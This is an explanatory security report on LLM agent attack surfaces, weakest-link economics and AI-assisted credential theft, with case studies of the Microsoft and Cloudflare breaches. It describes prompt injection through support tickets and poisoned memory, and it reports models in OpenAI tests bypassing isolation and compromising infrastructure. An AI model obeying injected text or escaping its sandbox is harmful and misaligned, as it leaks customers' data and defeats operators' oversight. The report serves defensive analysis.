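# Attack surfaces and weakest-link vulnerabilities in deployed LLM agent systems

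## What an agent system is made of and where it is controlled

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. A chatbot only answers in text, but an agent can also look up a record, edit a file, run a program or send a message. The model itself only produces text, so it depends on ordinary software, called the harness, to feed it text, run the tool calls it proposes and enforce limits on them. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the basic cycle as a loop in which the model receives a prompt and proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model for the next round.

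The attack surface of a system is every point where an outsider can put data in, take data out or influence what the system does. Its weakest link is the route to the attacker's goal that takes the least effort. Gertler and colleagues place much of an agent's attack surface in the harness, because that is where outside text turns into operations.

One example is a company's support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks customers up in a database and sends replies by e-mail. It does all three through tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent actions or data. The harness connects to these servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. An administrator uses a web console to write the agent's standing instructions, connect tool servers and choose which actions need a person's approval.

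### One request, step by step

An employee asks the agent system to answer an open ticket from a customer whose refund has not arrived. The company's login system checks who the employee is, and the harness relies on that check to accept the request as a legitimate instruction, just as ordinary business software would.

The harness then combines the administrator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request into the text that the model will read. The tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the tool servers, and the harness trusts them because an administrator once connected those servers. The harness still trusts a tool that changes after that vetting, and Gertler and colleagues list such changes among the known attacks.

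The model replies with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, here "fetch ticket" and a ticket number. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says that structured calling turns a model's free-form suggestions into something a machine can execute. Published advice differs on how much the harness should check the model's reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs it. The two positions are compatible if the harness leaves the reasoning alone and checks the action, but a developer who takes the first position literally will leave out that check.

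*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness design that handles every proposed call in four phases. The harness (1) normalises the call and prepares a plan, (2) checks permissions and dispatches what passes, (3) turns the result into text for the model, and (4) redacts or cleans that text. The permission check is a control point, a place where the system allows or refuses an action. For the support agent, the harness might run ticket lookups automatically, hold any e-mail to an unfamiliar address until an employee approves it, and refuse all deletions.

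An approved call goes to a tool server, which usually has to prove to an outside service that it may act. To send mail, the server presents a token, a string that usually works for anyone who holds it. This token came from an OAuth grant, in which someone at the company agreed that the agent could act on the support mailbox. The account the tool server uses is a non-human identity, meaning that it belongs to software.

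The mail provider checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail. It has no access to the ticket or the employee's request, so it cannot distinguish a reply the employee wanted from one an attacker induced. The token's scope therefore matters. Least privilege means giving each identity only the access its task needs, which in this case is permission to send from one mailbox but not to read every mailbox in the company. Dehghantanha identifies overly broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through connected services.

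Last, the tool returns the ticket's text, which joins everything else the model reads, and the loop starts again, with a database lookup and then an e-mail. This step tends to get the least checking. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the parties whose instructions an agent should follow: the developer, then the operator that runs the agent, then the user, and last the environment, meaning whatever the agent encounters while working. A ticket belongs to the environment, but most implementations return tool results to the model without marking their low rank. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack in the survey's tool layer to it. That explanation is probably too simple, because the same layer includes cases where a series of individually permitted calls adds up to more than anyone meant to permit,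 and labeling tool results would not obviously stop those.

The unmarked ticket makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model follows it as an instruction. A stranger could submit a ticket that asks the model to include another customer's details in its reply. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate this from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. The danger Willison describes arises when one agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The support agent has all three through the database, the tickets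 and e-mail.

### Control plane and data plane

Engineers split many systems into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane sets who may do what, and includes identities, permissions, settings, instructions and management consoles. The data plane handles the work itself. In the support agent, the console, the approval rules and the scope of the mail token belong to the control plane, while tickets and customer records belong to the data plane. In well-built conventional software, nothing a customer writes in a ticket can change a permission.

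The telephone network once lacked this separation. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how, in the 1960s, a 2,600 Hz whistle into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, because the network carried control signals on the same channel as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the flaw went away only when a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. The article places prompt injection in the same class of flaw, along with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field.

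Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the standing instructions and the ticket as one run of text, and any label the harness puts around the ticket is also part of that text. Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* cites a case in which text hidden behind a Reddit spoiler tag led a browser agent to leak two-factor authentication tokens.

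The harness can keep the planes separate even though they blur inside the model. *ActPlane* (2026) describes software projects as keeping their policies either in natural-language files or in deterministic settings, and the two behave very differently under attack. If an administrator types "never send customer records outside the company" into the console's instruction box, the sentence is meant as a control but works only as text alongside the ticket. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". A list of permitted recipients in the harness runs as code, whatever the ticket contains. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) takes this furthest, with a design in which every governance component is ordinary code rather than a prompt.

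Such code can only enforce distinctions someone wrote into it. A recipient list, for example, will allow a message to a genuine customer even if the message contains another customer's order history. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) defines two policies for a harness. A permission policy specifies which agents may use which tools and resources, and an information-flow policy constrains what information agents may share. The distinction is useful even for a single agent. The support agent may read the database and send mail, but it causes harm if it emails one customer's data to another.

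Sandboxing is another control, and it fails separately from permissions. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, networks and programs a running process can reach. Gertler and colleagues point out that a correctly isolated process can still take destructive, unauthorised actions inside its own workspace, and that a careful approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. They therefore object to descriptions that report a single "security layer".

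A figure from OpenAI gives some indication of how much the surrounding software matters. During internal tests in July 2026, the company's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. Gertler and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments afterwards, the models' propensity to attack out-of-scope infrastructure fell by more than 100-fold in some conditions under a production harness and system prompt. This result comes from a single evaluation. The comparison also changed the harness and the written instructions together, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from enforced limits and how much from wording.

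### Three maps of the attack surface

Researchers have divided agent systems in several ways. Dehghantanha sorts attacks into eight groups by where they enter, from prompts to the supply chain. Chu divides the system into seven layers by what each one trusts. The memory layer, for example, trusts whatever it retrieves. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers and follows the order of events from input through planning, decision and tool execution to output. Memory and coordination span these stages. Placing the parts of the support agent in each scheme shows how the schemes differ.

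| Part of the support agent | Dehghantanha | Chu | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a ticket | Prompt and content | Tool execution, as a tool's result | Input, as a tool's output |
| Token for the mailbox | API and cloud | Tool execution, as the operator's authorisation | The step from decision to tool execution |
| Tool server from an outside supplier | Tool, or supply chain | Ecosystem | Malicious tools |
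| Notes kept about past customers | State and memory | Memory | Memory |
| Web console | No group | No layer | No stage |

All three maps locate the danger where text leads to action, recommend least privilege, and treat any single safeguard as insufficient. Chu states the last point formally: a control that reads only one layer's material has no power against an attack confined to another. A filter that reads only employees' requests, for example, will miss a malicious ticket. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that layers share no material, and real attacks cross layers. In Chu's worked example, which also involves a support agent, an attachment plants a false refund rule in the agent's memory, and six weeks later, in another session, the agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. A check on the attachment, the memory entry or the payment could have stopped it.

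The surveys also count how often researchers have studied each part of an agent system. Ling and colleagues found planning in 227 of their papers and tool execution in 209, against 82 for memory and 20 for coordination between agents. Chu's 116 papers yielded 144 placements, of which 32 were in the model itself and 12 in the wider ecosystem of packages and tool servers. These figures measure research attention, as Ling and colleagues note of their own, and are little guide to how often attackers use each route. Chu was the only coder, and his search largely left out vendor advisories and security-conference talks, where accounts of real intrusions often appear first.

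The most obvious omission from the three maps is a separate place for the console, the page where one person can rewrite the agent's instructions and widen its permissions. Dehghantanha does list insiders with access to configuration among the attackers, and Chu makes the operator responsible for tool authorisation and logging. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closer to including the console, with a "deployment and maintenance" stage that covers exposed endpoints, weak monitoring and misconfigured logging.

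The categories also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. Dehghantanha proposes a measure that comes close to this, the privilege-escalation distance (PED). It is defined on a graph of the system whose nodes are stages and whose arrows are permitted influences. PED = min dist(u, p) is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input u to any privileged action p. In the support agent, one such path has three steps, from the ticket to the model's context, to the proposed call, to the sent e-mail. An approval stage before sending adds a fourth. Each step counts as one unless the evaluator decides otherwise, so the approval stage adds the same distance whether the employee reads every message or approves them all unread.

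### Established controls and newer ones

Control points in an agent system differ in maturity, meaning how well each one is documented, tested, monitored and owned by someone. Organisations have had decades to work on the controls in ordinary software, such as logins, per-account permissions, input validation, sandboxes and audit logs. Agents still need all of them. Ling and colleagues regard access control and isolation as the agent defences closest to mature software security. The hard part, they say, is engineering. Developers often know where validation ends and privileged execution begins in a conventional pipeline, but they can easily lose track of that boundary in an agent.

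Agents also need newer kinds of control. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data an actor may reach, from action control, which governs what the actor may infer, call and do at the moment of acting. Access control determines whether the support agent may open the customer database, while action control determines whether it may send a particular message to a particular address after reading a particular ticket. Other recent additions include labels that record where a piece of text came from and rules for revoking something an agent has stored in memory.

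Published ratings show how established these techniques are, but an established technique can still be weak. Dehghantanha rates stripping scripts and macros from documents as highly mature, source labelling as medium and resistance to poisoned search results as emerging. Yet stripping scripts and macros does nothing against an instruction in plain English. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) rates prompt-level defences as well established and defences for multi-agent systems as largely exploratory, but Dehghantanha finds that attackers can bypass input sanitisation and guardrails.

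Such ratings also describe techniques in general, whereas maturity here refers to one control in one organisation. The support company's login system probably has an owner, an alert for odd sign-ins and a regular test, but the agent's approval rules may date from a pilot project whose members have moved on. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes harness settings in tiers for the user, the project and the organisation, with organisation-level limits that no project can override. These limits protect a company only if somebody sets them. If nobody has written an organisation-wide rule about outgoing mail, the pilot team's choice still applies.

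## Why attackers pick the weakest control

An attacker who wants the support company's customer records doesn't have to defeat its well-run login system if the pilot team's forgotten approval rule lets the records be sent out by e-mail. Because one unprotected route is enough, the company has to secure all of them. A weak control does more harm when attackers can use it to bypass the strong controls than when they must still get past them.

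### Parallel routes and successive layers

Suppose an attacker tries n separate entry points, and the attempt on entry point i succeeds with probability pᵢ. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a system has ten entry points that fail independently, nine with a 5% chance of failing and one with a 30% chance. All ten hold with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.70, or 0.441, so the chance of a breach is 55.9%. Halving the weak one's failure rate to 15% lowers the chance of a breach to 46.4%, while halving a strong one's, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers it only to 54.7%. To beat the single repair to the weak one, the defender would have to halve the failure rates of eight of the nine strong ones, which would lower the chance of a breach only to 45.7%.

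When an attacker must get past several layers in turn, the chances of passing each one multiply, provided the layers fail independently. If a malicious ticket gets past a text filter 30% of the time, and the e-mail it produces gets past the approving employee 20% of the time, then 6% of attempts succeed. But a ticket subtle enough to fool the filter may also fool the employee. If the two checks fail on the same tickets, up to 20% of attempts can succeed.

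The formula for parallel routes also assumes that the attacker tries every entry point. In the example, an attacker who can make only one attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time by picking an entry point at random, but 30% of the time if they know which one is weak. The formula doesn't account for this fourfold difference.

### The iterated weakest link

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) summarises a model, first published in 2009, in which the outcome depends on the attacker knowing more than the defender. One defender owns an asset that faces n possible attacks, each with one matching defence. The defender knows the price of each defence, such as a firewall or intrusion detector, but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The model uses these estimates to rank the attacks from least to most expensive. The true costs vary around the estimates, and σ measures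 how widely. At σ = 0 the estimates are exact.

In each round of the game, the defender decides which attacks to block. The attacker, who knows the true cost of every attack, then picks the lowest-cost unblocked attack and carries it out only if the gain exceeds the cost.

In their numerical example, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and we can assume the attacker gains the same amount. There are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000 and each further one costs $1,000 more, so the 11th breaks even and the rest lose money. If the cost estimates are exact, the best number of defences is therefore 11, including one against the break-even attack. The other 14 attacks stay open, but nobody uses them.

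The answer changes under uncertainty, and it depends heavily on whether the defender chooses once (fixed defence) or can add defences after seeing what attackers do (adaptive defence). The return in the table is the loss avoided minus the spending, divided by the spending.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
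| Fixed: return on spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Adaptive: best number of defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Adaptive: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Adaptive: return on spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

The jump from 12 defences to none follows from the normal distribution that the model uses for the errors. At σ = 1, 11 defences would leave about an 18% chance that one of the remaining attacks was actually cheap enough to be profitable. A twelfth defence cuts this to 2.4%, so it is worth buying. At σ = 4, 11 defences would leave a 79% chance. They would save the defender about $5,000 a round on average, but the published returns imply that they cost about $16,500. Buying more than 11 would not pay for itself at those prices either. Partial protection is worth little in this model because the attacker switches to an attack that the defences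 don't cover.

An adaptive defender starts with fewer defences, takes some losses and then blocks the attacks that have proved cheap. At σ = 1 this gives a better return than choosing every defence in advance, even though more attacks succeed. Böhme and Moore conclude that a firm can sensibly underinvest at first, even against known threats with known remedies, and that some breaches are a side effect of a sound strategy. They add that a moderately uncertain defender should buy more defences early if defences need a large initial outlay. They also note that the model leaves out harm to others, such as customers whose records leak.

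The conclusion also depends on the size of the loss. In the example, an attack takes 2.5% of a $1 million asset, which is a tolerable loss if it shows the defender which control is weak. A company that loses its whole customer database in the first attack gains little from applying that knowledge in later rounds. Waiting for attackers to reveal the weak controls is therefore more defensible when an agent can read one mailbox than when it can read all of them.

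Böhme and Moore use British payment cards as their real-world example. When UK banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops and losses from cards lost or stolen inside the country both fell, as the banks had forecast. But the banks had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would change methods. Criminals went on cloning UK cards but withdrew the cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protection, and "card-not-present" fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card details, rose far above the banks' forecast. Many banks then began to deploy readers that check a PIN for online payments too.

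The sequence fits the model well, since defenders close the cheapest route and attackers move to the next. It illustrates the model more than it tests it, because Böhme and Moore use hypothetical values for what each kind of card fraud costs a criminal. The sequence also shows, as the model does not, that a defender can improve every control it owns and still send attackers towards one it doesn't own. The foreign cash machines were outside the UK banks' own systems, much as a tool server from an outside supplier is outside the support company's.

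### Two meanings of "undocumented"

In the model, σ represents how badly a defender can misjudge what an attack costs. Documenting, testing and monitoring a control are the usual ways to reduce that error, so it is reasonable to treat an immature control as having a large σ of its own. This interpretation goes beyond Böhme and Moore's model, which does not mention documentation and applies a single σ to every attack.

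Suppose the support company estimates that its login page and its approval rule would each cost an attacker $27,000 to defeat, for a gain of $25,000. It has tested the login page thoroughly, and that estimate is right. Nobody has tested the approval rule, so its estimate has a standard deviation σ of $4,000. There is then a 31% chance that defeating the rule costs less than $25,000, which would make it worth attacking. The rule is just as likely to cost more than $29,000, but this doesn't offset the risk, because an attacker would already leave it alone at $27,000. With ten independent controls like the approval rule, the chance that at least one costs less than $25,000 to defeat rises to about 97.5%.

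An attacker who looks only for the easiest route will tend to end up at a neglected control, even without searching for one, because that is where the defender's estimates are most often wrong and where mistakes stay uncorrected. A neglected control may still turn out to be strong, and this argument doesn't establish how often real breaches begin at one.

Monitoring also matters because the adaptive defender improves by seeing which attack worked. If the approval rule keeps no log, the company may learn that customer records have leaked but not how, so it cannot tell which control to repair. The approval rule then stays unchanged, like the fixed defence in the table, where an attack succeeds in every round at high uncertainty.

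"Undocumented" can mean that a control is unknown to its defender or unknown to the world, and only the defender's ignorance favours the attacker. In the model, the attacker starts with full knowledge, but a real attacker needs time to work out a control that no outsider has described, and that time is part of the effort of the attack.

Suppose the pilot team once connected the support agent to a tool server built on a popular open-source package. The company doesn't know the server is there because it appears on no list of the company's systems, but anyone can read the package's code and its published flaws. The approval rule could be the opposite case. If someone wrote it down, tested it and gave it an owner, the company would understand it well, while a stranger would have to discover it by trial and error. Publishing the rule would help attackers a little, but losing the only internal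 description of it would help them more, because the company could then no longer notice that the rule was wrong.

Secrecy from outsiders still has some value, but it tends not to last. AT&T's secrecy about its control tones stopped protecting the telephone network once callers learned what a 2,600 Hz whistle did. A defender who relies on secrecy is in effect assuming that the secret will stay hard to discover.

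### When several parties defend

Böhme and Moore model a single defender who makes all the choices. In an agent system, one team may connect the tool servers, another write the approval rules and a supplier maintain the code, and each decides how much effort to put into security. Economists treat this as a public-goods game. Hal Varian applied it to computer reliability in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), drawing on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer. In the weakest-link version, the group's protection equals the effort of whoever does least, just as a levee protects everyone behind it only up to the height of its lowest point.

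Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), extend Varian's game to many players and give each a second option. A player can spend on protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, or on self-insurance such as backups, which makes the loss smaller. Player i's payoff is

Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − b·eᵢ − c·sᵢ

Here M is the player's starting wealth, p the chance of an attack and L the loss. The player chooses a protection effort eᵢ and a self-insurance level sᵢ, both between 0 and 1, at unit prices b and c. H is the group's protection level, which in the weakest-link game is the smallest eᵢ in the group.

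Effort above the group's minimum is wasted, so in equilibrium every player who protects chooses the same level. Many such levels are stable, including poor ones. For example, suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs b = 4 and full self-insurance costs c = 6. The best outcome is that everyone protects fully and pays 4. But if the group's shared protection level is below two thirds, protection plus the remaining expected losses costs more than self-insurance, so every player does better by switching to self-insurance and paying 6. In general, the threshold is (pL − c)/(pL − b).

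The good outcome is more fragile in larger groups. If each player has a small chance ε of making no effort, the chance that at least one of N players makes none is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same formula as for parallel routes. With ε at 1%, that is about 10% for ten players, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumour of one defector can make the whole group switch to self-insurance.

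They also define a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected player. Their examples include spammers who want any machines they can get, attackers with limited skills who rely on automated tools, and insiders who know where the damage would be greatest. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, so the game has no equilibrium in which players choose without randomising. For almost all settings, the players together spend more than would be best for the group. A planner would have one player make no effort and serve as the target, ideally a decoy machine with nothing on it, while the others spend next to nothing.

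That result depends on the attacker always beating the weakest player. In a variant where protection can defeat the attack and costs no more than self-insurance, full protection by every player becomes an equilibrium.

One game leads to too little protection and the other to too much, so it matters which one describes a given case. Teams inside one company are mostly in the weakest-link game, because a bad tool server exposes the records that every other team has protected. Separate companies facing an attacker who wants any credentials from anywhere are closer to the weakest-target game. Both games simplify heavily by assuming that all players decide at the same time and pay the same prices. They also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, so attackers never respond to how profitable their attacks are.

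*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates attackers who respond to defenders. The simulation starts with 5,000 organisations, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers, with sizes and prices drawn from public data where possible. In each round, every organisation invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever minimises its expected loss. An organisation that spends 1% of its resources on security, roughly the real average, has a 28% chance of stopping an attack. Each ransomware group then picks 100 organisations at random and attacks those it can afford to attack and expects to profit from.

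When organisations chose freely how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs. With a compulsory minimum of 1%, they still lost everything, but most of their wealth went on security instead of ransoms. With a 2% minimum, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% within about ten rounds, before the attackers had grown rich enough to pay for attacks on such targets, and the attacks ceased. The organisations also spent less on security in total than under the 1% minimum. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

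A weakest-link rule emerged in this simulation without being programmed, because the groups funded themselves by attacking poorly defended organisations and used the proceeds to attack well-defended ones. The attackers did not know any victim's defences and worked from an average. This supports Böhme and Moore, because it suggests that weak defenders can endanger strong ones even when attackers lack full knowledge.

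The exact figure of 2% deserves little trust, so the case for some minimum is stronger than the case for any particular one. Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that their model matches reality, and real organisations don't lose everything. Most of the runs also leave out economic growth. When organisations' wealth grew by 1% or more per round, they outgrew their losses even as their security fell to nothing. The simulation also doesn't let a breach at one organisation give attackers access to another, which is how many agent systems would fail, since they share tool servers and tokens. That omission probably makes the weakest-link effect look smaller than it is.

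### Where real attackers differ

The attacker in Böhme and Moore's model calculates profit precisely, and some real attackers come close. Hastings and Sethumadhavan cite an estimate that the Conti ransomware group took in $104.4 million and spent $31.2 million. Other attackers want secrets, reputation or disruption, so money is a poor measure of their gain. The argument still works for them if we count time, skill and the risk of getting caught instead of money, but nobody can then calculate how many defences would make them stop.

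A harder problem for the model is that finding the cheapest route also costs money. If checking a control costs the attacker s, checking all 25 in the worked example costs 25s before the attack begins. At s = $500 that is $12,500, more than the $10,000 profit on the cheapest attack. A sensible attacker would check a few controls and take the first one that looked profitable. Search costs therefore protect weak controls that no attacker has checked, and they make real attacks less concentrated on the cheapest route than in the model.

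The effort of searching for new routes also encourages attackers to reuse familiar ones. An attacker who already has the tools and experience for one kind of route needs less effort to use it again, so the easiest route for that attacker may not be the easiest for others. The group that Google calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, is a possible example. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), it has repeatedly compromised public software libraries and then used malicious programs to steal credentials from the developers who rely on them. In spring 2026 it replaced one such program with another that concentrates on the automated pipelines that build and release software. The group may have kept to the same kind of route out of habit or because it was still the easiest, and the available evidence doesn't show which.

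The model also assumes that every successful attack brings the same gain. In the support agent, a malicious ticket might cost an attacker $200 and yield one customer's details worth $500. Taking over the administrator's console might cost $30,000 and yield data worth $100,000. The control on tickets is far weaker, but attacking the console is the better investment. A control is therefore the weakest link only for a particular goal, and a company that ranks its controls by weakness alone may fix the wrong one first.

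Stolen credentials blur even that distinction, because the thief often doesn't know what a key opens until trying it. A minor server that holds one forgotten key to a payment system gives an attacker an easy way into a valuable target. Attackers who collect keys in bulk don't need to know beforehand which servers hold such keys.

### Cheaper searching in 2026

Several campaigns in 2026 suggest that searching for weak controls now takes attackers less effort. In one that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, observed in the second quarter, an attacker apparently after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up an AI system there to harvest other people's credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) lists the system's parts: an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and playbooks for scanning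 and harvesting. The chatbot ran the scans, adapted when a task hit a problem and changed IP addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the victim's cloud addresses.

The system collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that this included the time spent planning and building it. This is the most important detail for the effort of searching, since preparing a new tool and fixing it when it breaks used to take a skilled person's time. Google's account, published on 8 September, omits the exact count, the names of the attacker and the organisation, and what became of the credentials, as EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes.

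A larger campaign ran from 9 to 19 November. The security company CloudSEK gained access to the attacker's infrastructure and described the operation in *React2Keys* on 30 November. The attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 machines linked to more than 400 organisations. The credentials included keys to AI platforms, cloud accounts, databases and payment systems. Collecting credentials in bulk like this makes a minor server worth attacking. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, adds that the attacker tested the stolen credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones.

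Every one of these machines had the same flaw, React2Shell, which affects React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) points out that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had included React2Shell since December 2025 and that ready-made attack code was widely available. The owners of these machines either did not know they were exposed or had not acted on it, and the reports do not distinguish between the two. An inventory would address the first problem, and a deadline for fixing the flaw would address the second.

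The attacker found new targets with little effort. Websites need a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and public logs record each new certificate. The attacker's software checked six of these logs every three minutes, so it could probe a vulnerable server within minutes of it going online. A company that planned to finish securing a new server in its first week would have been too late. The attacker also left behind a login key that keeps working after the owner repairs the flaw.

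Watching public logs doesn't require AI, though, and criminals scanned the internet in bulk long before language models. CloudSEK describes the operation as AI-powered and fully automated, but we can't tell from the published totals how many credentials a conventional scanner would have collected in the same ten days. Nobody has published what either campaign cost its operator. CloudSEK and Google also sell security products, so they have a reason to present such attacks as new and serious, though CloudSEK did recover a 1.9-million-line log from the attacker's systems.

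The two campaigns are also better evidence of how attackers find weak targets than of how they find the weakest control within one target. React2Keys looked for a single known flaw across thousands of organisations, as in the weakest-target game, but at great speed. Böhme and Moore's attacker compares many controls within one organisation. The second-quarter case is somewhat closer to that because the chatbot adjusted its approach when something failed, but it too was harvesting widely. A scan of public servers would not reveal the support company's approval rule. An attacker would first need to get inside, or to send tickets and watch the replies.

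In the simulation by Hastings and Sethumadhavan, losses rose less than proportionally when each ransomware group could attempt more attacks per round, because the groups began to compete for the same victims. If AI agents multiply the number of attempts, similar competition may limit the damage, but it would do little to protect organisations with weak defences, which would face the first attempts.

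Google's September research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to autonomous attacks. Its emphasis had changed by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) carried the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had found Russian-speaking hackers using an AI system, which it calls exploit_agent, to run an attack without human help.

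Otto also reports that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, had predicted in September that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Noisy traces hurt an attacker only if a defender notices them in time. The support company might catch a burst of failed logins within minutes because it has an alert for them. A similar burst against the approval rule would go unnoticed because that rule isn't monitored, so fast, noisy tools make unmonitored controls easier to attack than monitored ones.

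## Identity and cloud breaches that began at neglected controls

Böhme and Moore's model predicts that an attacker who can compare a company's controls will end up attacking one the company has misjudged. Four well-known breaches seem to fit this prediction. Each began at something minor: an old test account, a few credentials nobody had replaced, passwords stolen years earlier, or a firewall's permissions. None involved an AI agent, but the attackers used the same kinds of tokens, service accounts and cloud permissions that agents rely on.

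### A test account at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate systems. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the attackers got in through an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud, with separate accounts and settings.

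The attackers needed only a password to log in because the account lacked multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They found the password by "spraying", or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid lockouts. They routed their traffic through home internet connections, whose addresses change often and belong to ordinary users.

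The attackers were able to get from a test account to executives' e-mail because they also found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created their own OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them in that environment. Then they used the old test application to give their applications the full_access_as_app role, which lets a program open mailboxes without a user signing in. Applications like these can also let an attacker keep access after the victim closes the first stolen account.

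Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that the attackers read the mailboxes of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. In March 2024, Microsoft said the attackers had also used information from the stolen email to access some of its source code and internal systems.

Microsoft has not said why a test application had such broad access. In *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, the cloud-security company Wiz infers that the application could also create and change other applications. That inference assumes the attackers avoided creating anything in the production tenant, where Microsoft was more likely to notice.

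The tenant lacked MFA. Microsoft says that if the same team set it up today, mandatory policies would ensure that it had MFA. This suggests that the company improved its rules for new systems without applying them to this old one. Microsoft advised customers to review every highly privileged identity, especially unknown or disused ones, and to limit each application to the mailboxes it needs.

### Four credentials at Cloudflare

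Cloudflare, whose large network speeds up and protects websites, used a company called Okta to manage its employees' logins. In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta and obtained credentials for Cloudflare's systems. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's prompt response had contained the incident.

Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of exposed credentials, but it missed one service token and three service accounts because it mistakenly believed they were unused (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*).

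On 14 November, nearly four weeks after Cloudflare discovered the Okta breach, an attacker began trying the credentials. The attacker could not log in to Cloudflare's Okta or its dashboard, but used one of the service accounts to enter an Amazon cloud environment. That environment contained no customer data and had no connection to Cloudflare's main network.

The next day, the attacker used the service token to get through Cloudflare's gateway to its internal wiki and its bug tracker, Jira. A second service account, belonging to the planning application Smartsheet, had administrator rights in Jira. The attacker used them to create a user account that looked like a normal employee's and, on 22 November, to install a remote-control program.

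The attacker viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and gathered 76 of them for download. Cloudflare could not confirm that the code left its systems but treated it as stolen. The attacker also read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug-tracker tickets, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

The attacker used the Smartsheet account for eight days without setting off an alert. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion only when the attacker changed something the company monitored. At 15:58 on 23 November, the attacker added the account to an administrator group, and an automated alert reached the security team two minutes later. Staff disabled the account within another 35 minutes.

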